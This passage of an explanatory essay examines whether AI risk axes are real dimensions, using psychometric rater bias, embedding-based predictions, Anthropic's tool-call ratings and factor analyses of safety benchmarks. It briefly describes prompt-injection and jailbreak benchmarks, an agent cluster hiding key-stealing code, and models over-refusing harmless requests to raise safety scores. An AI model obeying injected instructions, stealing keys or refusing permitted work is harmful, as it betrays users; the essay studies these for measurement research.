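The test in the first row takes the least work, because researchers need only the scoring rules and the facts behind each rating. If much of the correlation remains, they could try the second. They might ask 200 shops to take part, double the refund limit in a randomly chosen half, and record the other features for six months. If the features affect one another, the agents with higher limits should gradually gain access to more records and have less of their work reviewed. If a common cause such as the owner's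 trust explains the original correlations, those features should not change, unless the experiment itself changed how much the owners trusted their agents. The researchers could check for that by asking the owners how much they trust their agents at the start and again every month.

Bundling by suppliers also produces correlations from the first day, so it needs a separate check. This check could look at shops that chose their components one at a time. If refund limits and data access were unrelated among those shops, the factor would describe the supplier's packages, and it could disappear as soon as the supplier changed them.

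The explanations can also be true together. Owners' trust may set the features at launch, the features may then affect one another and strengthen the correlations, and an assessor may count the refund limit under three axes. Rescoring the axes and following deployments from launch would show roughly how much each contributes to a correlation. If most of the correlation came from double counting, a framework's designers could remove that part by rewriting the scoring rules, without changing the agents.

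## Could the dimensions lie in the raters' concepts and not in the systems?

Rewriting the scoring rules would stop one fact from counting under several axes, but ratings can also correlate because the raters believe certain properties go together. Suppose an employee has to rate the opacity of an agent that she knows works without supervision. If she has never tried to find out why it refused a request, she may assume that it is hard to understand because it is so independent. If enough employees assumed this about enough agents, their ratings would contain a factor that combined autonomy with opacity, even if the two properties were unrelated among the agents.

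### Rating strangers

In 1966 the psychologists Frank Passini and Warren Norman had students rate each other's personalities after less than 15 minutes in the same room, without talking. A factor analysis of these ratings gave much the same five factors that Norman had found among people who knew each other well. The students can't have learned in that time whether responsible people are also persevering, so they must have relied largely on their own ideas of which traits go together.

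The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade developed this into the systematic distortion hypothesis. *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* (Semin and Greenslade, 1985) describes it as the claim that people who rate somebody from memory confuse "what is like what" with what is likely. Someone who remembers a colleague as friendly may also recall him as talkative because the words have related meanings, regardless of how much he talked. If the hypothesis is right, correlations among remembered behaviours should resemble judgements of similarity in meaning and differ from correlations among behaviours an observer records as they happen. Shweder and D'Andrade reported several studies with this pattern, and Shweder argued that belief in general personality traits may rest on an illusion.

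Semin and Greenslade replied that the effect depends on the kind of word. They had 225 students imagine an introvert, an extravert or an unspecified person, either in everyday life or in a setting such as a pub or a seminar. The students rated how often the person would do ten things, such as laugh, criticise or smoke, and how well six adjectives, such as "lively" and "reserved", would fit. Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning. On average, similarity in meaning correlated 0.83 with the correlations among the adjective ratings, but only 0.24 with those among the verb ratings. This shows that the verb ratings depended less on meaning, but not that they were accurate, since the people were imaginary. Still, it suggests that assessors should rate what an agent does ("issues refunds without approval") rather than what it is like ("autonomous").

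Another reply, which McCrae and Costa made in 1987, is that the five factors appear in both self-reports and other people's ratings, and that different observers agree about the same person. In their data, adults' self-reports correlated with their friends' average ratings at 0.25 to 0.62, depending on the factor. A shared vocabulary could explain why everyone's ratings have the same five factors, but not why a man and his friends agree that he is unusually careless. So language may supply much of the structure even when the scores contain real information about the person.

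One could also defend the ratings by arguing that people consider "talkative" and "lively" similar because they have met many people who are both. A match between meaning and ratings then wouldn't be a distortion. This defence is weaker for AI agents, because most raters have known few of them and may get their ideas about what goes with autonomy from news stories or science fiction.

### Predicting answers from the wording

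Researchers can now estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning without asking anyone. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. If the embeddings of two questionnaire items are close, people will probably answer them alike. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of "Today is Monday" and "Tomorrow is Tuesday". Using older text-analysis methods, the study explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in the response patterns of surveys about leadership, motivation and work, but wording predicted little in a personality test.

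Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, ran a harder test by predicting the correlations before collecting the answers. They used 246 items that were new to their model, which 387 people then answered. After they allowed for sampling error, the predicted and observed correlations between items correlated at 0.59. For correlations between whole scales the figure was 0.84, so the predictions from text accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the observed correlations. Accuracy ranged from 0.34 for items about attitudes to 0.75 for items about work. But the model had also been trained on people's answers to earlier surveys, so its predictions weren't based on meaning alone. Without that training, the same model reached only 0.33 for items.

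Researchers can even run a factor analysis without respondents. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, did this for 50 statements about personality and compared the result with the answers of 874,434 people. The similarity in meaning between pairs of statements correlated at 0.46 with the correlations between people's answers to them. The criteria for the number of factors tied between five and six, and they kept five. Three of these corresponded mainly to one trait each, while the other two mixed extraversion with agreeableness. On an index where 1 means identical loadings, the match with the factors from people's answers ranged from 0.92 for openness to 0.52 for agreeableness.

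Mismatches between the wording and the answers are more informative than matches. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which the general factor was almost the same in the wording as in the answers. But insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor only in the answers. "I sleep badly" doesn't mean anything like "my body aches", so this correlation probably comes from the patients. A factor in risk ratings would be more convincing if it also connected items that don't have similar meanings.

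#### When a model does the rating

The problem may be worse when a language model gives the scores. In *COMPASS 2.0*, Lin (2026) scored interviews with 275 people against 25 items from questionnaires on depression and post-traumatic stress. In the first sample of 189 people, the correlations among one embedding model's scores matched the similarity of the items' wording at 0.68, but matched the correlations among people's own answers at only 0.42. After Lin controlled for wording, the 0.42 fell to 0.03.

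A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents a deployment's description by two numbers, (x, y), and the definitions of two risk axes by (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). It scores the deployment on an axis by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

similarity of the two definitions: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

score on the first axis: x

score on the second axis: 0.8x + 0.6y

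If x and y are independent random numbers with the same variance, the two scores also correlate at 0.8. The ratings then have exactly the structure of the definitions, even though the descriptions are pure noise. Real descriptions don't vary equally in every direction, so the match is usually less exact.

Lin also paired each interview with another person's questionnaire answers. This didn't change the agreement between the two correlation patterns, because reordering the people doesn't affect the correlations among the items. But depression scores from another model, which judges whether speech supports or contradicts a statement, correlated at 0.54 with people's own totals and nearly always between −0.15 and 0.14 with the shuffled ones. So the speech did contain information about how distressed each person was, although most of the apparent structure came from the questionnaire. Lin's main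 test could reliably detect only strong structure beyond the wording, so it may have missed some moderate structure.

### A control for AI risk ratings

The designers of a risk framework could use the same idea before anyone rates a system. They would measure the similarity between every pair of axis definitions, run a factor analysis on the similarities and publish the result as a prediction. Then assessors would rate a few hundred deployments, and the designers would compare the two structures. These figures are invented:

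| Pair of axes | Similarity of definitions | Correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy and decision authority | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| autonomy and opacity | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| data access and irreversibility | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The designers learn little from the correlation of 0.75, since they could have predicted it from the definitions. The correlation of 0.60 is more interesting, because the definitions give no reason to expect that agents with access to a lot of data also take irreversible actions. The designers could look for an explanation in the deployments, such as a supplier that sells both features together.

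A correlation can match the wording of the definitions and still be real, because designers may have written similar definitions after noticing that two properties go together. Embeddings are also bad at recognising opposites. Hommel and Arslan found that a standard model rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32). It might likewise treat "acts without approval" and "asks for approval" as near-synonyms, though ratings of the two should be negatively correlated. People who judge the definitions themselves would avoid this mistake.

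Raters may also share beliefs that the definitions don't contain, such as the employee's belief that independent agents are hard to understand. To detect these, the designers could follow Passini and Norman and have a separate group rate the deployments from product names alone. If this group's ratings produced the same factors as the ratings of assessors who had studied the logs, the factors probably didn't come from the logs. The assessors' scores could still be accurate for particular deployments. To find out, the designers would have to check whether agents with higher autonomy scores close more cases without staff.

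*When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) recommends a similar separation for questionnaires. Researchers can use the structure of the text as a starting assumption, but they shouldn't count it as evidence from respondents.

### Dread and unknown risk

The best-known map of risk with only a few dimensions is explicitly a map of what people think. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses rated 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, on nine characteristics. These included how voluntary the risk is, how well scientists understand it and how much people dread it. The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard, correlated the characteristics across hazards and found that two factors described most of the pattern. This approach became known as the psychometric paradigm.

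In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic placed 81 hazards on a map with two such factors. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on it. "Unknown risk" combines being unobservable, unfamiliar, new and slow to cause harm, and chemical technologies scored particularly high. Lay people's judgements of risk followed dread closely, while experts' judgements were closer to expected deaths per year. The map therefore helps predict which technologies the public will want regulated, but it isn't suited to predicting deaths.

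Averaging the ratings first also makes the dimensions look stronger than they are in any one person's mind. Each rating consists of the hazard's average and the individual's deviation from it. If *b* is the share of the variance that lies between hazards, and it is the same on two scales, then

correlation of individual ratings = b × (correlation of averages) + (1 − b) × (correlation of deviations)

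Suppose b is 0.25, the hazards' averages on "dread" and "catastrophic potential" correlate at 0.9, and the ratings' deviations from those averages correlate at 0.1. The individual ratings will then correlate at only (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30.

In 1997 Claire Marris and colleagues analyzed risk ratings by residents of Norwich, England, both as averages and person by person, and found a lot of variation between people that the averages did not show. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that the classic characteristics explain only about a fifth of the variance in individuals' ratings of risk, far less than they explain in averages.

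In a study of attitudes to AI, Philipp Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 people in Germany rate 71 statements about what AI might do in future, from medical care to warfare. Across the statements, perceived risk and perceived benefit explained about 96 per cent of the variance in perceived overall value. That figure is based on each statement's average ratings, and respondents may disagree with one another about any of the statements. It is also high partly because "beneficial" and "valuable" mean nearly the same thing. The result is good evidence that people weigh benefits against risks when they judge AI, but it doesn't show whether the uses they consider risky cause more harm.

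### Anthropic's ratings of tool calls

A much larger set of ratings comes from Anthropic, which scored 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. The company's model, Claude, scored the risk and the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. Four of the clusters that they list as extreme are:

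| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in apparently legitimate features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The routine checks and the theft of access keys have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores, so Claude didn't simply give each call one overall mark. But it is hard to say what a risk score of 2.2 means for an agent that trades on its own. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and Claude had no fixed criteria for any level. The researchers left them open so that Claude could take account of things they hadn't anticipated. They say the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting a single number.

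A correlation between risk and autonomy needs only comparative scores, but it also requires the rater to keep the two concepts apart. Suppose that risk and autonomy are unrelated across clusters, but Claude adds 0.3 points of risk for every point of autonomy. If the clusters' autonomy has a standard deviation of 1.5 and their risk, before this bias, one of 0.8, the averages will correlate at

(0.3 × 1.5) / √(0.8² + (0.3 × 1.5)²) ≈ 0.49

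Averaging makes this kind of bias easier to mistake for a finding. If each score also had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, the scores of individual calls would correlate at only 0.18. Averaging thousands of calls removes the random errors but leaves the bias, because the same model scored every call. The bias could also lower the correlation, if Claude treated routine automation as harmless and so gave autonomous calls lower risk scores.

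The published examples can't show whether risk and autonomy are positively or negatively related. The two scores correlate at −0.47 across the ten clusters that Anthropic lists, but the researchers chose each cluster because it was high on one score or the other, and selecting clusters this way tends to produce a negative correlation by itself. Their plot of all the clusters shows few that are high on both.

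The scores might also follow the wording. Three of the five clusters listed for high autonomy have "autonomously", "automatically" or "automated" in their names, and none of the five listed for high risk does. But the names and the scores may both describe the same fact. The researchers could check by removing such words from the text that Claude reads and seeing whether its scores change.

Cluster averages also leave out differences between agents that do the same job. *AI Contextual Measurement for Recovering Individual and Group-Level Effects* (Jiang, Wang and Wu, 2026) splits AI-generated scores of people's jobs into an occupation's average and each worker's deviation from it. Only the deviations can show whether differences within an occupation matter. Similarly, cybersecurity agents might on average be riskier and more autonomous than agents that send reminders, even if the more autonomous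 of two cybersecurity agents is no riskier than the other. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI-generated scores reproduced survey results less well when the AI had to infer several related concepts at once, which is a reason to be cautious about scores of risk and autonomy that come from the same material.

Anthropic reports other limits. Its researchers saw each call with its context but couldn't reconstruct whole sessions, and a customer's staff may have reviewed actions later without leaving a trace in the data. The researchers couldn't separate real use from safety tests, and they suspect that many of the riskiest clusters were tests. For privacy reasons, they also couldn't inspect the customers' data themselves. Claude could answer "not inferable", and the researchers compared its classifications with internal data where possible.

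The validation results in Anthropic's notes concern human involvement. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved in a call, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. This error could affect the autonomy scores too, because a call would look less autonomous if Claude wrongly thought a person was supervising it. A direct check would have one group of people score a sample of internal calls for risk and another group score the same calls for autonomy, with neither group seeing Claude's scores.

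### When several models agree

Using more models may not solve the problem of a single rater, because models that learned from similar text probably share many associations. If "autonomous" often appears near "dangerous" in news stories, several models may connect the two. In a 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

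Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra raters. If the errors of *k* models correlate at *c*, their average is only as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent raters. Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore worth about 1.6 independent raters, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

Research on models' self-descriptions suggests that consistent answers can come from the questions. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models could identify which trait an established questionnaire item was about from its text, but they were close to chance when the items were realistic scenarios. A model that recognises the trait can give consistent answers about it without having any stable disposition. In related work, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses the wording of questions to model a pattern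 that 50 models share in their answers to 45 questionnaires.

*Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own states, such as wellbeing, interest and focus, with estimates of the same states from probes of the models' internal activity. In four of six pairs of states, the correlation between the probe estimates didn't explain the correlation between the ratings. The probes may be poor measures, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But it is what we would expect if the models associated the words for these states more closely than the states themselves are related.

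Researchers can test whether models are rating a system or the words used to describe it by editing the descriptions. They could first raise the refund agent's limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars and change nothing else. A model that is rating the deployment should give it a higher risk score. They could then restore the limit and replace "autonomous agent" with "refund software" throughout, without changing what the system does. The scores should match those for the original description. If ten models all gave higher scores for the word "autonomous" but not for the higher limit, their agreement would come from the wording.

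## What structure has been found in data on AI models themselves?

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, avoid some of these problems because a model's score depends mainly on its answers rather than on an assessor's impression of it. Several teams have run factor analyses on tables of these scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

These studies analyse models, so their results can't show whether autonomy or opacity is a real dimension of deployments. If two shops built refund agents on the same model, and one capped refunds at 50 dollars and the other at 5,000, the data would still have only one row for the model and no column for the caps. The studies do show how factor analysis behaves when applied to AI, and they use far more data than the four scored systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published.

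### One factor of capability

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Two typical benchmarks should therefore correlate at about 0.75, so a model that scores higher than others on one benchmark will probably score higher on the rest too.

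Kearns reviews earlier work with a similar result. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a statistical model with a general factor fit their benchmark data. That factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance among 591 language models. They also tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that model didn't fit.

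How general such a factor is depends on the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. In one, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model must choose the figure that completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a set of tests with more picture puzzles might well have needed a second factor to explain the scores.

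### How much of the factor is model size?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Larger models do better on most tests, and this alone makes scores on different tests correlate.

Kearns looked for this effect in the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of problems, which included detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of code draws. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the problem sets shared. Model size explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a proxy for size and shouldn't count as a capability.

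The alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equations:

ability = w × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

score = loadings × abilities + error

Each ability has its own w, so size can help with some abilities more than with others. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, because no AI model can score above 100 per cent or, on average, do much worse than guessing. The three largest factors in Kearns's statistical model account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance, so none dominates.

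However, the size term doesn't seem to be why the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and the split was almost the same (41, 37 and 14 per cent). Adding size did improve two measures that balance fit against complexity. The structured model also predicted scores on new problem sets with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

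A simpler calculation in the same thesis better shows how much size matters. The average correlation between problem sets was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, it fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some, but probably not most, of the tendency of models to do well or badly on all the problem sets. Other aspects of scale, such as the amount of training data, may explain some of the rest.

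Even if model size explained the whole factor, the factor would still reflect a real property, since developers choose a model's size and changing it changes the scores. It would be a mistake, though, to call the factor "reasoning ability" and then credit a company's new training method with an improvement that came from building a larger model.

### How many factors are there?

The number of factors varies a lot between studies. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight factors for 60 models and 44 tasks, with names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". They relied partly on the common rule of keeping a factor for each eigenvalue above 1. This rule works badly when there are many tasks and few models, because chance correlations produce large eigenvalues. A table of random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would have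 about 18 eigenvalues above 1. They also wanted the factors to explain 85 per cent of the variance together, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, takes chance into account:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random table and put them in order of size.
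3. Keep the first real factor if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue in, say, 95 per cent of the random tables. Then compare second with second, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 models' scores on three such benchmarks and two tests of knowledge. The first component described 48.7 per cent of the variance, or 40.8 per cent when they used the models' ranks instead of their scores. With five sets of scores, these shares correspond to eigenvalues of 2.44 and 2.04. Shuffled scores typically gave a first eigenvalue of 1.71, and the threshold for keeping a factor was 2.18. The 40.8 per cent share in the rank-based version was therefore too small to count as a factor. The score-based version would pass the same threshold, but a factor that disappears when ranks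 replace scores is weak evidence of a real dimension. Wang and colleagues do not claim that a latent factor exists.

In large samples, parallel analysis has the opposite weakness. With thousands of models, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so even a minor pattern can pass. Passing means a pattern is unlikely to come from sampling error, but the pattern may still be unimportant. Kearns kept five factors using this test, but two of them explained little of the shared variance.

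### Which agent is safest?

The three agent-safety benchmarks in the audit test different behaviour. R-Judge asks a model to tell safe from unsafe records of what agents have done. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material that its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On each benchmark, a different model came first among the 18 (higher scores are safer):

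| Model | R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order whichever half of its questions Wang and colleagues used. The benchmarks may disagree partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, may have scored well partly because it couldn't do what it was asked.

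After an adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round their safety training). We would expect some agreement, because both tests are about complying with harmful requests. The correlation is evidence that they measure something in common, but not that they measure safety in general.

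The audit also shows how unreliable small samples can be. When Wang and colleagues had only seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the result for 18 models was unstable, since leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on the developer.

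### Three safety factors and three kinds of scorer

A much larger study gives better evidence that safety isn't a single dimension. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions in total. Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability while allowing for differences between questions. In the version they used, the probability that a model passes a question is

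P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88 per cent of the time.

The study estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance but fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32, when researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent. The three-factor solution met one of the usual standards of fit, but no solution got the error index below 0.06.

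| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| | AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | answering harmless requests | language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity model (BLEURT) |
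| | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string matching |
| | Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string matching |

The two benchmarks that define the third factor are the only two scored by string matching, which checks whether a reply contains specific phrases. The other two factors also group benchmarks by type of scorer. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread across all three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss the overlap between factors and scorers.

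The match between the groups and the scoring methods could be a coincidence. If the eight benchmarks fell into groups of four, two and two at random, the two that use string matching would form a pair one time in 14. All three groups would match the scorers only one time in 210, but that figure exaggerates the evidence because it depends on treating the classifier and the text-similarity model as one type of scorer, a choice nobody made beforehand. String matching could also plausibly make scores correlate whatever the questions were about, because a model that refuses in unusual words may fail on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

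Scoring is unlikely to explain everything, though. The first and third factors correlate at 0.65, so the benchmarks scored by string matching have a lot in common with those scored by language models. Scoring the stored replies to all the refusal benchmarks in the same way would test this directly. If AdvBench then joined HarmBench on the first factor, the third factor would have been mostly a product of the scoring.

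Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are unsure about the third factor. One form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and an analysis of the individual questions also supported two by one criterion. The only conclusion they consider robust is that there are at least two dimensions. They describe the factors' names as summaries of the loadings, not validated constructs.

The best-supported structure is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering requests that only look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. If most of the benchmarks in an average safety score reward refusal, a developer could raise a model's score by making it refuse more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

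### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai and colleagues tested the effects of labels and scoring more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning", "knowledge", "refusal" or "bias", based on what its designers said it measured. They dropped four benchmarks because the best models scored hardly better than the middling ones, and four because the scores depended on the format of the answers. For example, one benchmark required one-word replies but included 52 questions whose correct answers had two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

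For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they compared how each pair ranked the models. On average, benchmarks with the same capability label, such as two reasoning benchmarks, agreed about as well as benchmarks with different labels, such as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Summarisation was the exception. In an analysis of individual questions, a single ability also predicted models' answers to knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as two separate abilities did. These results fit the single factor of Haznitrama and colleagues, and they mean that a company has little basis for using its model's rankings on two such benchmarks to claim that the model is better at reasoning than at knowledge.

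Safety labels failed in a different way, because benchmarks that shared a safety label correlated less with each other than benchmarks that shared a capability label. The average correlation was 0.29 lower. Within each of the labels for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of poor construction, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

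A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared label did. In a regression by Desai and colleagues, the coefficient was 0.28 for sharing a format (multiple choice, short answers that must match exactly, or free answers that a language model judges) and 0.14 for sharing a label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the one for label fell to about zero.

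Tests of bias show the same problem on a smaller scale. On average, the correlation between one test's scores for different groups was 0.72 higher than the correlation between different tests' scores for the same group. If "gender bias" were a property that different tests could measure, two tests of gender bias should agree better than one test's scores for gender and race.

The clearest case of a wrong label is BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias. One question reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ-accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to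 0.23). Companies that release a model often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias benchmark.

The data did support some labels, including the distinction between refusal and over-refusal. Benchmarks for the two had an average correlation of −0.42, and predicting the answers to their questions required separate abilities. This agrees with the conflict that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The correlation was −0.48 when Desai and colleagues used a different language model to judge some of the replies, so it didn't depend on one judge.

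### What the models are a sample of

Factor analysis treats each model as an independent case, but many language models are closely related. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two entries in their catalogue seem to be the same model under different names. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Desai and colleagues kept related models but calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families. Resampling single models would have made the results look more certain than they are.

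The population of models also changes quickly. Desai and colleagues compared models released before October 2024 with later ones. Most of their conclusions held for both groups, but the correlation between refusal and over-refusal weakened from −0.51 to −0.30, and the advantage of format over label in predicting agreement nearly doubled. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which would make even a complete collection of public models a biased sample of all the models they have trained.

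A model can change while keeping the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online model's scores on 34 per cent of TruthfulQA questions differed from its scores two months earlier. They had expected ordinary variation of about 2 per cent.

Nobody has drawn the benchmarks from a defined domain either. Haznitrama and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose eight, five of them about refusing harmful requests, so a strong refusal factor was likely from the start. "Safety" might have looked like one dimension if all eight benchmarks had resembled HarmBench.

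### What carries over to deployments

The number of factors found among models doesn't carry over to deployments. A general factor of capability among models would produce a similar factor among deployments only if owners gave more tools and freedom to more capable models. Many owners probably do, but a new law or a stricter insurer could change that even if the models stayed the same.

Shop size can cause a similar problem to model size. A large retailer may give its refund agent a high limit and access to many customer records simply because it has more customers and more expensive goods. These features would correlate in a survey of shops, and a factor analysis might produce a factor that researchers call "agent power" but that mostly measures shop size. Researchers could record each shop's number of customers and check whether the features still correlate among shops of similar size.

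Shared suppliers would cause the same trouble as related models. With *p* unrelated features and *n* independent cases, the largest eigenvalue that chance is likely to produce is roughly

(1 + √(p/n))²

With eight features and 500 independent shops, chance could produce an eigenvalue of about 1.3. But if the shops all used the default settings of 12 suppliers, there would be only 12 independent cases, and chance could produce an eigenvalue of about 3.3, or 41 per cent of the total variance. An ordinary parallel analysis with 500 random rows would wrongly keep a factor of that size. The researchers could avoid this by generating 12 random suppliers and copying each one's features to all of its shops.

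The effects of scoring suggest that ratings of deployments will show large method effects. Benchmarks have fixed questions, and their format still predicted agreement better than their label did. An assessor who rates a deployment's autonomy has to choose the evidence as well as judge it, so the method can affect the rating more. But survey designers can follow Campbell and Fiske's advice and measure every axis by every method, which people who collect existing benchmarks usually can't do.

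The conflict between refusal and over-refusal also has a plausible counterpart in a shop's refund agent. An agent that rejects every request never pays out wrongly, but it denies customers money they are owed. If a framework has several scores for preventing wrongful payments and only one for treating customers fairly, the shop can raise its average by making the agent stricter. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would reveal this.

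Researchers can give every model the same questions, but deployed agents do different tasks. An agent that handles simple complaints may close more cases without staff than an equally independent agent that handles disputes. To compare refund agents fairly, researchers could send them all the same 500 simulated requests while keeping each shop's actual limits and permissions. Each shop's staff would also need to handle the cases its agent passes on, because human oversight is part of the deployment.

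## Do the axes predict harm or improve decisions?

An axis can be worth using even if it doesn't measure a real dimension. In 2000 the American psychologist Peter Zachar argued that psychiatric disorders are "practical kinds". On his view, psychiatrists choose categories like depression to serve a purpose, such as picking a treatment or predicting how an illness will develop, rather than finding them ready-made in nature. Another purpose may call for other categories. Someone could defend autonomy levels in the same way. If the levels help the shop decide which agents to watch, it can use them without settling whether autonomy is a latent variable.

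Blood pressure shows how strong this defence can be. It varies continuously, and nothing in the body marks the point where "high" begins. But in a US trial published in 2015, doctors treated 9,361 people at increased risk of heart disease, aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. The group with the lower target had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate about a quarter lower. Two years later, US cardiologists lowered the diagnostic threshold from 140 to 130, with evidence that treating people below the old threshold could help them.

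Defenders of risk axes need evidence that the levels lead to better predictions, decisions or communication than a simpler scheme would. The shop can already sort its agents by refund limit, which takes a minute to look up, so rating their autonomy is wasted work if it doesn't identify the risky agents any better.

### Does an axis add anything to a forecast?

Suppose a regulator knows each deployment's sector, how many cases it handles and how serious a mistake could be. To test whether the autonomy level improves predictions of harm, analysts could rate a few thousand deployments and count the harmful incidents over the next year. They would fit one forecast using the three known facts and another that also uses the level, then compare the two on deployments they hadn't used for fitting. If the second forecast is more accurate, the level has what psychologists call incremental validity.

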